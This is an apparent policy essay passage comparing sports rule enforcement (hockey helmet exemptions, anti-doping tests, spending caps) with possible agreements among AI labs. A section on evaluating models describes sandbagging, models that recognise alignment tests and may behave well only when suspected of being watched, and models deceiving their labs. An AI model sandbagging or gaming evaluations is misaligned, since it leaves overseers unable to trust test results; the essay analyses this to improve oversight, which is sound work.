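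If playing without a helmet had given players a real advantage, more than one of them would surely have tried it, which suggests that by 1992 helmets had become a habit that hardly needed a rule. Labs probably can't rely on habit in the same way, because skipping a slow precaution would save a lab just as much time ten years after the rule began.

### How long an exemption lasts

The helmet exemption shrank as players retired and newcomers replaced them. If 30% of players are exempt at the start and a sixth of them leave each year, the exempt share after n years is 30% × (5/6)ⁿ. The table also shows the case where every player active at the start is exempt, which is closer to what the 1979 rule allowed.

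| Years after the rule begins | If 30% start out exempt | If everyone starts out exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 100% |
| 5 | 12% | 40% |
| 10 | 5% | 16% |
| 17 | 1% | 5% |

The calculation assumes that the league stays the same size, that exempt players leave at a steady rate, that none of them return, and that the rule applies to every replacement. It also assumes that every exempt player uses the exemption for as long as he plays.

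That last assumption was wrong for hockey. The league had 21 teams in 1979, and each dressed 19 players for a game, so 5% after ten years would have been about 20 players. Barry writes that you could have counted the players without helmets on your fingers, so some exempt players had evidently changed their minds.

The NHL has used similar clauses since. It required helmets for referees and linesmen from 1988–89 but exempted those it already employed. Eleven of its 60 officials still worked bareheaded in 2000. The last bareheaded referee put on a helmet in 2006–07, about 18 years after the rule began, which is about as long as the players' exemption had lasted. In 2013 the league made visors compulsory for players who had played fewer than 25 games. The Hockey News' *The final four NHL skaters who play without visors* found that 83 exempt players were still active after the 2024–25 season,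 but only four went without a visor.

Other sports have phased in rules too. When baseball banned the spitball in 1920, it let established spitball pitchers keep throwing it. Wetting the ball makes its flight harder to predict, so those pitchers kept an advantage that newcomers couldn't have. UEFA phased in its limit on squad costs over three seasons, from 90% of a club's revenue to 70%, but applied each step to both old and new clubs.

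### What phase-in clauses buy and what they cost

A phase-in clause mainly helps a rule win support. When the NHL required helmets in 1979, the players with the most to lose were those who played without one, and the clause exempted them. Most of the players the rule did cover hadn't reached the league yet and had no say. The league had rejected helmet rules three times, so the exemption may have been why this one passed. But far more players wore helmets by 1979 than in 1971, which would have made any helmet rule easier to pass.

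Hockey's neck guard rules suggest that an exemption for current players isn't always necessary. After a skate blade killed Adam Johnson in a game in England in October 2023, the American Hockey League, the main development league below the NHL, required neck protection for all its skaters and officials, according to ABC News' *American Hockey League mandates neck protection this season*. The NHL's new labour agreement requires it only of players who make their debut in 2026–27 or later. The NHL may have exempted current players because its stars are harder to replace than players in a development league.

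Exempting existing players delays a rule's full effect. Visors became compulsory in 2013, but some of the league's players were still exposed to eye injuries more than ten years later. Applying different rules to different players also causes confusion and disputes. Brad Marsh, another of the last bareheaded players, missed a day of training camp in 1992 because his new team's owner doubted that the exemption was legal. The NHL also requires helmets in warm-ups, but only for players who debuted in 2019–20 or later. When two teams broke that rule within a few days, the league sent a memo and was not expected to go beyond a warning (AP's *NHL sends memo about wearing helmets in pregame warmups*).

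The Anti-Doping Code gives newcomers no such exemption. An athlete who takes a banned drug before joining a sport hasn't broken the rule against using it. But if the drug is still in his body when a tester takes a sample after he joins, he has broken the rule against its presence.

### Exempting old models

An AI rule could exempt every model trained before a certain date. The exemption would usually shrink much faster than in hockey, because labs replace models more often than teams replace players. If exempt models did 30% of the work and that share halved every six months, it would be below 2% after two years. Open-weight models are an exception, since people can keep using them indefinitely.

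But a lab could build on an exempt model and claim that the result was still the old model. An agreement could address this by applying WADA's distinction. A lab that joined would face no penalty for having trained a dangerous model earlier, but it would have to test and restrict that model like any other.

The NHL announced its helmet rule in August 1979 but set the cut-off at the previous 1 June, so no player could rush to sign a contract and escape it. If labs learned of a cut-off a year in advance, they would have a reason to start training early, which could speed up the race for that year. A cut-off in the past avoids this, though it may seem unfair to a lab that has already spent money on a model.

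### Exempting old companies

A closer copy of the helmet rule would exempt today's labs and bind only new ones. This would be nearly useless, because the established labs build the most capable models. The exemption would also last much longer than one for players, because a company can operate for much longer than a player's career. And it would protect the leaders from new competitors, which critics of an antitrust exemption already suspect them of wanting.

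Exempting even one strong lab could ruin the agreement. In the harsher version of the five-lab example, a lab benefits from holding back only if all five do, so exempting the fifth lab to win its support would remove the other four labs' reason to take part.

MacTavish mostly endangered himself, so it was reasonable for him to sign a waiver accepting the risk and for the league to let him. A lab that builds a dangerous model endangers people who have never heard of it, and it can't sign a waiver for them. This is the main reason to think the grandfather clause, which worked tolerably in hockey, would be a mistake for AI companies.

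It would make more sense to apply the rule to the leading labs first and exempt newcomers until they catch up. A compute threshold does this automatically, because a small new company won't reach it. The established labs would then have the most to lose, so their votes would be harder to win. But a government wouldn't need their votes, and labs that fear the race have a reason to accept a rule that binds their strongest rivals.

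### Staged duties and the EU's dates

Duties can also grow in stages, with each stage starting on the same day for every lab. A lab might first have to report large training runs, then admit evaluators, and later pass tests before using a new model internally. Each lab gets time to prepare, and none is permanently exempt.

The EU's AI Act combines phased start dates with exemptions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed several of those dates in July 2026. In the Act, "high-risk" refers to sensitive uses such as hiring, education and biometrics, not to the dangers that worry frontier labs most.

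| Duties | New models or systems | Those already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Had to comply by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | 2 December 2027 | Exempt while the design stays the same |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt while the design stays the same |

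The date for older general-purpose models comes from the Act's 2024 wording (*Article 111, EU AI Act*). Sarah Pearce of the law firm K&L Gates lists the general-purpose provisions, which are the most relevant to frontier labs, among those that remain on schedule. Older models get two years to comply rather than a permanent exemption, and most commercial labs will probably have replaced them by August 2027.

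The exemption for high-risk systems is closer to the helmet clause. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a company may keep selling a type of system that was lawfully on the market before the date, but the full duties apply once its design changes significantly. This condition stops a company from selling a new system as an old one. It may also discourage companies from improving old systems, including by making them safer.

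A late start also gives opponents time to change the date. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the law postponing them by 16 months appeared only nine days earlier. Companies that had prepared on time gained little from doing so and may wait next time to see whether a deadline holds.

The European Commission had wanted these duties to begin some months after it confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were ready, or on a final deadline if that came first. The Council and the European Parliament insisted on fixed dates. Companies can plan for a fixed date, but it may arrive before they know how to comply.

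For pacing, a fixed date could also come too late. In September Amodei estimated that the danger of a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet was 6 to 12 months away, and a phase-in like the EU's takes two years. Labs could instead agree that the next stage begins for all of them as soon as any lab's model passes a set danger threshold. The rule would then tighten as fast as the technology advanced, but a lab close to the threshold would have a strong reason to dispute a finding that its model had passed.

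## Testing for hidden breaches

Athletes' drug use and much of an AI lab's work are hidden, so rules about either depend on tests. Anti-doping organisations have far more practice at testing than anyone in AI. Laboratories analysed 288,865 samples in 2023, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*, and 3.2% more in 2024, according to Athletics Illustrated's *India is the most doped country for third consecutive year*. The tests still seem to miss most athletes who dope.

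### From the athlete's door to the laboratory

Doping control starts with choosing whom to test. Random selection is fair, but it uses many tests on athletes with little reason to dope, so testers also look for signs of risk. At World Aquatics' 2025 championships, software tracked swimmers' performances as they competed and produced risk scores to help testers choose, according to Swimming World's *World Aquatics, ITA Delivered ‘Rigorous’ Anti-Doping Testing in 2025*.

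It also matters who selects the athletes for testing, because a host country's agency might go easy on home athletes, and rivals may suspect favoritism even if there is none. *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that from January 2027 the host country's agency will no longer plan the tests or select the athletes at an Olympic Games.

Athletes know when competitions take place, so someone who dopes in training may stop early enough to test clean at the event. So that they can catch this, testers also visit homes and training camps unannounced. The International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs testing for many federations, collected 54.6% of its samples outside competitions in 2024, according to ITA (2025). For World Aquatics the share in 2025 was 76%.

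A surprise visit works only if the tester can find the athlete. American athletes in the highest-risk group have to name one hour of every day when they will be available for testing, as *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* explains. Three failures within 12 months break the rules even if nobody ever finds a drug. Penny Oleksiak, Canada's most decorated Olympian, accepted a two-year suspension for this in November 2025. According to Athletics Illustrated, such failures typically mean that an athlete is playing the system. Some athletes surely are, but an athlete can also forget to report a change of travel plans, and the rule means officials don't have to work out which happened.

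Unannounced drug tests have never reached every athlete. A third of the athletes at the 2022 world championships in athletics had not been tested outside competition beforehand. By 2025 that share had fallen to 20.6%, and 52.9% had been tested three or more times, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman More OOC Testing by NADOs Complementing AIUs Work*.

The athlete's urine or blood goes into two sealed bottles, A and B, labeled with a number instead of a name. A WADA-accredited laboratory tests the A bottle. If it finds a banned substance or signs of a banned method, it reports a positive result, formally called an "adverse analytical finding" (defined in *Gender Differences in Anti-Doping Rule Violations Based on a 19-Year Data Analysis*). The athlete can then ask the laboratory to test the B bottle, and can watch or send someone to watch. If the second analysis doesn't confirm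 the first, the case normally ends. This protects athletes against a laboratory's mistake but not against a contaminated supplement, because the drug would be in both bottles.

Laboratories can also store samples and retest them when better methods exist. In Paris in 2024, testers took 6,130 samples from 39% of the athletes, and the ITA will store them for up to ten years, according to The Star's *FOUR PER CENT INCREASE* (2024). Athletes have lost medals because of retests long after their Games. The risk of being caught by a future test may deter doping more than the test on the day.

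### How an athlete's past sets the limits

A biological passport is a record of an athlete's blood or hormone values over time, which experts search for changes that suggest doping. Cycling's federation pioneered it in 2008, according to *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*. The passport became official across anti-doping in 2009, according to *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*. Experts can use it to detect EPO's effects on the blood, which last longer than the drug itself.

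The blood passport tracks haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and the percentage of reticulocytes, which are newly made red blood cells. It also combines them into the OFF-score:

OFF-score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

Suppose an athlete normally has 150 grams of haemoglobin per litre and 1% reticulocytes. His score is 150 − 60 = 90. After he stops taking EPO, he still has extra red cells, so his body makes fewer new ones. If his haemoglobin is now 165 and his reticulocytes have fallen to 0.4%, his score is 165 − 38 = 127. The score rises by 37 while haemoglobin rises by only 15, because the fall in reticulocytes also raises the score.

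For each value, a statistical model then calculates the range in which the athlete's next reading should fall if he is healthy and not doping. The model starts with the averages for similar people and gives more weight to the athlete's own readings as they accumulate.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that haemoglobin averages 150 among comparable athletes, that their personal averages differ from this with a standard deviation of 8, and that any one athlete's readings vary around his own average with a standard deviation of 5. The model weights the population average by 1/8², or 1/64, and each personal reading by 1/5², or 1/25. After five readings that average 142, its estimate of the athlete's own average is

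(150/64 + 5 × 142/25) ÷ (1/64 + 5/25) ≈ 142.6.

The next reading should then fall within about 14 of that number 99% of the time. The range changes as follows:

| Earlier readings, averaging 142 | Expected range for the next reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 126–174 |
| 1 | 127–161 |
| 5 | 129–157 |
| 20 | 129–155 |

The model would flag a reading of 160 in an athlete with five earlier readings, but not in a newcomer. Readings after the fifth hardly narrow the range, because an athlete's blood varies from day to day. The real model also allows for sex, age, type of sport, time at altitude and other factors, as *Athlete biological passport* explains.

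A reading outside the range goes to experts, who look for an innocent explanation such as illness, dehydration or altitude training. Anti-doping organisations also use passports to decide whom to test next, according to *Ten years of collecting hematological athlete biological passport samples*. This is a good use of weak evidence because an extra test does an innocent athlete little harm.

The experts are necessary because a long passport will often contain an odd reading. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence*, which takes the athlete's side, describes a medallist who had 43 valid samples between 2014 and 2022. If each haemoglobin reading had a 1% chance of falling outside his range by luck, the chance of at least one doing so was about 35% (1 − 0.99⁴³). Two haemoglobin readings fell outside his range, one of them after a legal blood donation, but neither was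 unusual for the general population. Two of his reticulocyte readings were also outside his range.

Doped athletes can also escape detection, because small doses or late sampling can keep their values inside the range, according to an August 2026 review, *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*.

### How many users the tests miss

Athletics Africa reports that only 0.80% of anti-doping samples were positive in 2023, up from 0.77% in 2022. The share varies a lot between countries. India's agency had 260 positives from 7,113 samples in 2024, or 3.7%, according to Dawn's *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year* (2025). UK Anti-Doping had five from 2,151 tests in the last three months of 2025, or 0.2%.

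These shares are hard to interpret. India may have more doping than Britain, or its testers may be better at choosing whom to test, and a sample count doesn't show which. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Laboratories ran 67,386 analyses for EPO and similar drugs in 2024, nearly twice as many as in 2015, while positives more than tripled, from 46 to 149. The August 2026 review gives these figures but warns against using them to measure how many athletes dope.

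To find out how many athletes dope, researchers have to ask them in a way that makes it safe to answer honestly. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, by Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, reports such a survey at the 2011 world championships in athletics in Daegu, South Korea. The researchers approached 1,290 of the 1,841 registered athletes, and 1,203 agreed to answer on a tablet computer.

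Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday he knew. If that person was born between the 1st and the 10th of a month, he answered a harmless question about whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, he answered a question about whether he had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Only the athlete knew which question he was answering, so a "yes" didn't reveal whether he had doped.

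The researchers could still estimate the share of athletes who had doped. Out of every 1,000 athletes, about 329 should get the birthday question, and half of them, about 164, should answer yes. The other 671 get the doping question. If 457 athletes answer yes, roughly 293 of them must be answering the doping question, and 293 out of 671 is 43.6%. If *λ* is the share of all answers that are "yes" and *p* is the chance of getting the doping question, the estimate is (*λ* − (1 − *p*)/2) ÷ *p*.

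That was the result in Daegu, with a 95% confidence interval from 39.4% to 47.9%. Testers took samples from 440 athletes at the same championships and found two positives.

Some of the gap may come from careless answers. The athletes who answered fastest said yes more often, perhaps because they had just tapped "yes" on the opening screens and kept tapping it. When Ulrich and colleagues dropped the fastest 30% or more, the estimate fell to 30–31%. They argued that most other errors would have made the figure too low, since athletes who dope have more reason to deny it than clean athletes have to say they doped.

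A second survey of the same athletes gave a much lower figure, which was not published until *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022). Each athlete saw five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had an even chance of being true, so the average count would be 2 if nobody doped and 2.2 if a fifth did. This method put doping at 21.2%, with an interval from 9.7% to 32.7%. The results also suggested that about 32% of the athletes hadn't followed the instructions.

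Andrea Petróczi co-wrote both papers. In the second, she and her colleagues, who were members of WADA's working group on the question, warned against assuming that the higher estimate must be closer to the truth. The warning is reasonable, but their own method has a problem. At the Pan-Arab Games later in 2011, researchers used both methods to ask athletes about vitamins, minerals and herbal supplements. The first method put use at 70.1%, and the second put it at 8.6%. Supplements are legal and athletes have little reason to hide them, so 8.6% is hard to believe. If the second method missed most of the supplement users, it may have missed many dopers as well. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) re-examines both sets of answers.

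As another check, researchers used blood values to estimate that 18% of international track and field athletes were blood doping in 2011 and 15% in 2013, according to the August 2026 review. Those figures leave out steroids and most other drugs. A doping rate at Daegu of anywhere from about a fifth to somewhat under a half is therefore believable, and the usually quoted 44% is near the top of that range.

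Doping in other groups is probably less common. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies with about 46,000 participants. In the studies that covered several sports, 22.6% of competitive athletes admitted to doping at some point in their lives. A survey of 1,398 American athletes put the rate at 6.5–9.2%. Even that is about ten times the share of samples that test positive, though the survey counted athletes rather than samples.

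### Two calculations

The gap is less surprising given how little a single test can do. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of catching a user. The chance of escaping ten tests is then 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so ten tests a year catch about 40% of users. World Aquatics took about three samples per tested athlete in 2025. Three such tests would catch 14% of users, and catching 90% would take 45.

The calculation assumes that every test has the same chance of catching every user. In practice, some users are better at hiding. If half of all users can never fail a test and the other half fail 10% of the time, the average failure rate is still 5%, but ten tests catch only 33% of users, and no number of extra tests would catch more than half. It then makes more sense to develop a different test than to repeat the old one, and the biological passport was an attempt to develop one.

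False alarms limit what a test can do as well. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 athletes dope, and that a test catches 20% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 users | 20 | 80 |
| 900 clean athletes | 9 | 891 |

The test flags 29 athletes, 9 of whom (31%) are innocent. If only ten of the 1,000 athletes had doped, it would flag two of them and about ten clean athletes. So even if a test clears 99% of clean athletes, most of the athletes it flags can be innocent.

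Laboratory drug tests wrongly flag clean athletes far less often than the test in the table. At a false positive rate of 1%, UK Anti-Doping's 2,151 tests would have produced around 20 false positives, but they produced only five positives of any kind. The example is closer to the first flag from a biological passport. *Athlete biological passport* describes a result at 99.8% or above as "practically proved doping", which goes too far. The percentage measures how rarely a clean athlete would have such a reading, not how likely an athlete with that reading is to have doped. If the test in the table wrongly flagged only 0.2% of clean athletes and still caught 20 users, about 8% of those it flagged would be innocent.

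A second, independent check removes most false alarms. If it also clears 99% of clean athletes, the nine false alarms in the table fall to about 0.1. But it will probably also clear some athletes who doped.

It seems sensible to let tests of AI labs raise many more false alarms than doping tests do, as long as the first alarm only leads to a closer look. Sport can tolerate catching only 40% of drug users, because the others do limited harm and the risk of a ban deters some people. But there are only about five American frontier labs, and one hidden breach might ruin an agreement or cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. A false alarm might delay a lab by a few weeks while someone checks. Labs would accept this more readily if the closer look were quick and confidential.

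### Evaluating models from outside

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Labs run many on their own models, but outsiders run them too. The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and within about two years it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's work covers skills such as hacking, chemistry and biology.

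*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute that draws on 25 expert interviews, divides the job into three parts: auditing a model for worrying tendencies before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating when something goes wrong. The report examines how each could become harder as AI systems take on longer tasks with less supervision.

Several steps of a doping control would carry over to these evaluations, although the details here are inferences. Evaluators first need to know that they have the right model, because a lab could hand over a cautious version while its own staff used another. Sport solves this problem by sealing samples in bottles. Evaluators could compute a model's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight, and later check that the model on the lab's servers has the same fingerprint.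 Rival labs could see the fingerprint without learning anything useful about the weights.

Evaluators should also choose what to examine. A lab that cannot refuse testing but can pick which models are tested could still offer the projects least likely to reveal a breach, just as a host country could pick the athletes least likely to fail a drug test.

Unannounced access should be easier in AI than in sport, because a data centre, unlike an athlete, doesn't travel. A lab that knows the date of an inspection could stop a forbidden project for the day, but the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would be there every day. Even so, an evaluator with ordinary employee access might miss a secret project for months, because employees at large companies often can't see what other teams are doing.

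Labs could also keep a sealed copy of every frontier model so that evaluators could test it again with better methods. To limit the risk of theft, the lab could store the copy itself and give an outside body only its digital fingerprint. Re-testing would come too late to undo any harm, whereas a federation can at least pass a medal on to the next athlete. But re-testing could reveal that a lab's earlier tests were careless, and developers could withdraw models that are still in use.

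A clean test result for a model is weaker evidence than it looks. Evaluators can show that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may not have found the right instructions or tools.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. At the end of 2025, AISI had found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but it had no evidence that they did it spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). That finding is a year old, and models have improved a lot since. In December 2025 AISI also published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, using an auditing game in which some researchers plant a behaviour in models and others try to find it. Anti-doping scientists do something similar when they give volunteers a drug to see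 whether a test can detect it.

### Models that suspect a test

In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

An athlete who knows the testing date can be clean on that day and doped on the others. Similarly, if a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, evaluators will see only its good behaviour. They could then learn little from a high pass rate about what the model does for customers, or inside a lab when nobody is checking.

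Unlike an athlete who knows the test date, the model only suspects a test, and it might suspect one during ordinary work too. If it also suspects a test in 96% of real tasks, its suspicion can't help it tell tests from real work, and if it behaves well when suspicious, it will behave well nearly all the time. If it suspects a test in only 4% of real tasks, it can tell them apart almost perfectly. To interpret the 96% figure, we therefore also need to know how often the same model suspects a test when the work is real.

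An athlete who stops taking a drug before a test knows what he is hiding, but a model that suspects it is being tested may not be hiding anything. It may just be good at recognising artificial situations, and behave exactly as it would have anyway. Evaluators can investigate whether awareness of the test affects behaviour by running the same task with and without the clues that reveal it. If the behaviour changes, they have evidence that it does.

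Surprise, which sport relies on heavily, is also less useful here. A visit can surprise the lab's managers completely while the model can still detect the test from its contents, for example because the story is too neat or the files look invented. Evaluators need tests that look like real work, and the best source may be real work, such as records of tasks the model has already done for the lab's staff.

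AI evaluators have some advantages over drug testers. They can copy a model and run it thousands of times from the same starting point, changing one detail each time, whereas an athlete would remember the earlier tests. They can also examine the model's internal activity and try to weaken whatever part of it represents the belief that it is being tested. These methods are imperfect, and a model that can spot a test may also become better at spotting attempts to disguise one.

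Doping and AI also differ in who might be cheating. The person who breaks a doping rule is usually the person who gives the sample. An AI lab may break an agreement with a model that behaves perfectly, for example by training it with more computing power than the agreement allows. A lab may also keep every promise and still have a model that deceives it. Evaluations of the model's behaviour can help detect this deception, but they can't reveal that the lab broke the agreement.

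### Checking computing use

To find out whether a lab is secretly training a model, outsiders would need to know what its chips are doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they hold in memory, and that the lab keep a record of how it trained each model. Inspectors could then compare the fingerprints with the record and rerun small parts of the training to see whether the results matched. They would also have to track advanced chips from the factory, so that a lab couldn't train on chips nobody knew about.

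The records would have to be nearly complete. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips reached the EU's threshold in about 29 days. A lab with 100,000 chips could do the same with a tenth of them, so inspectors who accounted for 90% of its computing might still miss a training run that size.

A cheaper approach would copy the biological passport. Inspectors could record how much electricity and computing power each lab normally uses for customers, research and training, and investigate when the pattern changes. But customer demand could easily rise or fall by a tenth in a month, enough to hide the run in the example. As with athletes, a change would be more useful for deciding where to look than for proving a breach.

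Checks are easier when all the labs are in one country. An outside auditor could inspect every lab's records and tell the others only whether each one was keeping the rule, so rivals wouldn't learn each other's methods. The government could also require the labs to cooperate. Rules about large training runs seem easiest to verify, because such runs use many chips for weeks. Anthropic's 14-day limit on internal use is much harder to check, because a few researchers could break it with ordinary amounts of computing power.

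In a deal between states, each side would also have to worry that the other's government was helping a lab cheat. Satellites can show a large data centre and some of its power supply and cooling, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to go inside or rely on devices attached to the chips, and the host country would fear spying. WADA's new rule for the Olympics suggests that such a deal shouldn't let the country under inspection choose the sites. The United States and China would both find that hard to accept.

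An AI agreement would at least need fewer countries than anti-doping does. WADA's president said in Euronews' *WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect* (2026) that more than 60 countries had not finished preparing for the new code a month before it was due to take effect. Nearly all the frontier labs are in a few countries, and not many more countries make the chips or host the largest data centres.

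Labs could also use the Daegu survey's method. An outside body could ask employees whether they had seen a breach in the past year, and use birthdays to keep their answers private. If 300 people answered and 10% had seen one, the estimate would be about 10%, give or take 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect widespread rule-breaking, but the survey would miss a secret project that only five of the 300 knew about.

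## Auditing spending and other records

Drug testers can take a sample from an athlete's body, but a league that limits spending has to start from each club's own accounts. Anyone checking how much computing power or staff time an AI lab had used on something would likewise have to start from the lab's own records. Clubs have found several ways to make such records misleading, and labs could use some of the same methods.

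### How three spending limits work

The FIA limits what a Formula One team may spend on designing, building and racing its cars. The rules written for 2026 set the limit at $215 million a year, before adjustments for things such as inflation. Drivers' pay and marketing don't count toward the limit. After each year, every team adds up the costs that count and sends the total to the FIA, whose accountants check it.

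UEFA applies two rules to European football clubs. The current version of its break-even rule lets a club lose up to €60 million over three years if the owners cover the loss, or up to €90 million if its finances are otherwise healthy. Spending on youth teams, women's football and stadiums doesn't count towards the loss. The other rule limits the cost of the squad to 70% of income:

(wages of players and head coach + agents' fees + a yearly share of transfer fees) ÷ (revenue + profit from selling players) ≤ 70%

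A club that pays €100 million for a player on a five-year contract spreads the fee over those years, so he adds €20 million a year plus his wages to its squad costs. A club with an income of €400 million could spend €280 million, or 70%, on its squad. The Premier League, England's top division, has a similar limit of 85% from this season.

The National Basketball Association (NBA) negotiates a cap on team payrolls with the players' union. In 2025–26 the cap was about $154.6 million a team, and it can rise by at most 10% a year. Teams may exceed it in some circumstances, such as to keep their own players, but they pay a steep tax if their payroll passes a higher threshold, about $187.9 million that season. Players' endorsement income doesn't count toward the cap.

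All three limits depend on how a team classifies a payment and on whether the price is real. The price is least reliable when the other company has the same owner as the team, or some other reason to please it. How such a company can help depends on the rule:

| Limit | What a friendly company could do | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Formula One's cost cap | Sell the team goods or services too cheaply | The team must count them at a fair price |
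| UEFA's two rules | Pay the club too much for sponsorship | The club may count only the fair price as income |
| NBA salary cap | Pay the player directly | The team may not arrange such payments |

Suppose an airline with the same owner as a football club pays €60 million a year to put its name on the club's shirts, and valuers estimate from similar deals that the space is worth €25 million. The club may keep the whole €60 million but can count only €25 million as income. Otherwise, the extra €35 million would let it spend another €24.5 million on its squad under the 70% rule.

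Valuers can reasonably disagree about what a sponsorship is worth, because no two are quite alike. Clubs can also challenge the rules themselves. Manchester City brought what the Premier League called a "wholesale challenge" to its rules on deals with associated companies. The league said a tribunal found that a small number of elements of the rules broke competition and public law. One problem was that the rules didn't cover cheap loans from owners, which help a club in much the same way as an inflated sponsorship.

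### Red Bull's overspend

The dispute over Red Bull's breach of the 2021 cost cap was mostly about which costs counted. The team thought it had finished the year comfortably below the limit. The FIA reviewed the team's figures and disagreed about several items, including catering, travel and some employer social security contributions.

| Red Bull's 2021 accounts | £ million |
|---|---|
| Total reported by the team | 114.3 |
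| Costs the FIA added | 5.6 |
| Total according to the FIA | 119.9 |
| Limit | 118.0 |
| Excess | 1.9 |

The excess was about 1.6% of the limit, but the FIA accepted that it would have been only about £0.4 million, or 0.37%, if Red Bull had treated a tax credit correctly in its submission. In October 2022 the team settled the case by accepting a $7 million fine and a one-year, 10% cut in its permitted aerodynamic testing. The FIA said it had no evidence of bad faith or dishonesty.

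Some confusion was to be expected in the cap's first year, but every exclusion gives a team a reason to classify doubtful costs as excluded. Over hundreds of such choices, a team could gain a useful amount without telling an outright lie. The FIA needed people who understood both accountancy and racing teams to find £5.6 million in a budget of that size, and an AI rule with many exclusions would need similar specialists. This suggests that such a rule should exclude as little as possible, even if that means setting a higher limit.

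### Manchester City's nine seasons

In February 2020 UEFA banned Manchester City from its competitions for two seasons and fined the club €30 million, after concluding that it had overstated its sponsorship income between 2012 and 2016. The case began after a German magazine published leaked documents. That July the Court of Arbitration for Sport lifted the ban and cut the fine to €10 million, which it imposed because City had not cooperated. The judges found that most of the alleged breaches were either unproven or past UEFA's five-year limit for prosecution.

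The Premier League had started its own inquiry in December 2018. Hill Dickinson's *Manchester City’s ‘115 charges’* (2026) explains that the league's case was separate from UEFA's and governed by English law, so UEFA's five-year limit didn't decide it. The league charged the club in February 2023. The league's statement that day listed, among other rules, the duty to supply accurate financial information "in the utmost good faith". An independent commission finished hearing the evidence in late 2024, and the league announced the result on 29 September 2026.

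The commission found City guilty of every financial charge, covering nine seasons from 2009–10 to 2017–18. According to the Premier League, several sponsors had to pay only part of the fees in their contracts, and the club's owner, Abu Dhabi United Group, supplied the rest. City recorded the whole amount as sponsorship. In an invented example, a sponsor signs for £60 million but pays only £10 million, and the owner pays the other £50 million. The club could then spend £50 million more than a limit on losses was meant to allow.

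City also understated its costs. The Express Tribune's *Man City claim full ruling backs club's position* (2026) reports the finding that the club understated the pay of its former manager Roberto Mancini by more than £8 million, partly through a consultancy contract. The commission put the overstated revenue at more than £830 million. Adding the hidden costs brings the total above £900 million.

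City denies wrongdoing and appealed on 1 October. When the league published the full 958-page decision on 6 December, the club argued that the decision helped its appeal. City says the documents show that the government of Abu Dhabi, not the club's owner, paid part of the sponsorship money to promote tourism and investment, which the rules allowed. The commission rejected that account. Because the club's owner belongs to Abu Dhabi's ruling family, much can depend on who counts as a related party. The league expects the appeal to end in 2027, and the commission will decide on a punishment separately.

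The inquiry took almost eight years to reach a verdict, and the first season it covered had begun more than nine years before the inquiry did. City caused part of the delay. The commission found that the club had made "concerted efforts to stop and frustrate" the investigation. Other clubs have been accused of withholding their accounts. The complaint described in the Premier League Commission's *Summary of the Decision* (2026) alleged that Leicester City failed to hand over its annual accounts when the league asked.

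Such delays would make an agreement between AI labs nearly worthless, because a lab that might win the race next year has little reason to fear a verdict eight years from now. An agreement could set short deadlines for handing over records and treat a missed deadline as a breach. Any time limit on bringing a case should also pause while a lab is hiding evidence, so that the lab can't escape punishment by hiding it until the limit passes.

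City had outside auditors throughout those nine seasons, but the commission found that the club hid the true state of its finances from them as well. An auditor who sees a signed contract and a matching bank payment may have no reason to ask where the sponsor got the money.

### Kawhi Leonard's sponsors

The Los Angeles Clippers case was about a similar circle of payments, but in this one the money went to a player. In September 2025 the journalist Pablo Torre reported that Kawhi Leonard, the Clippers' star, had a $28 million endorsement contract with Aspiration, a company that sold environmental services and also sponsored the team. Nobody had announced the contract, and Leonard seemed to have done nothing for it. The NBA hired the law firm Wachtell Lipton, which interviewed 60 people, reviewed more than 200,000 pages and reported its findings in *Summary Report of Independent Investigators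 Concerning the LA Clippers and Kawhi Leonard* (2026).

The NBA's labour agreement forbids teams from giving players anything of value outside their contracts. A team may not recommend a player to a sponsor, and if a sponsor asks about him, the team may only pass on contact details. The investigators found that Leonard's uncle and business manager, Dennis Robertson, had pressed the Clippers to help Leonard earn about $10 million a year from other sources, and that the team then tried to arrange it.

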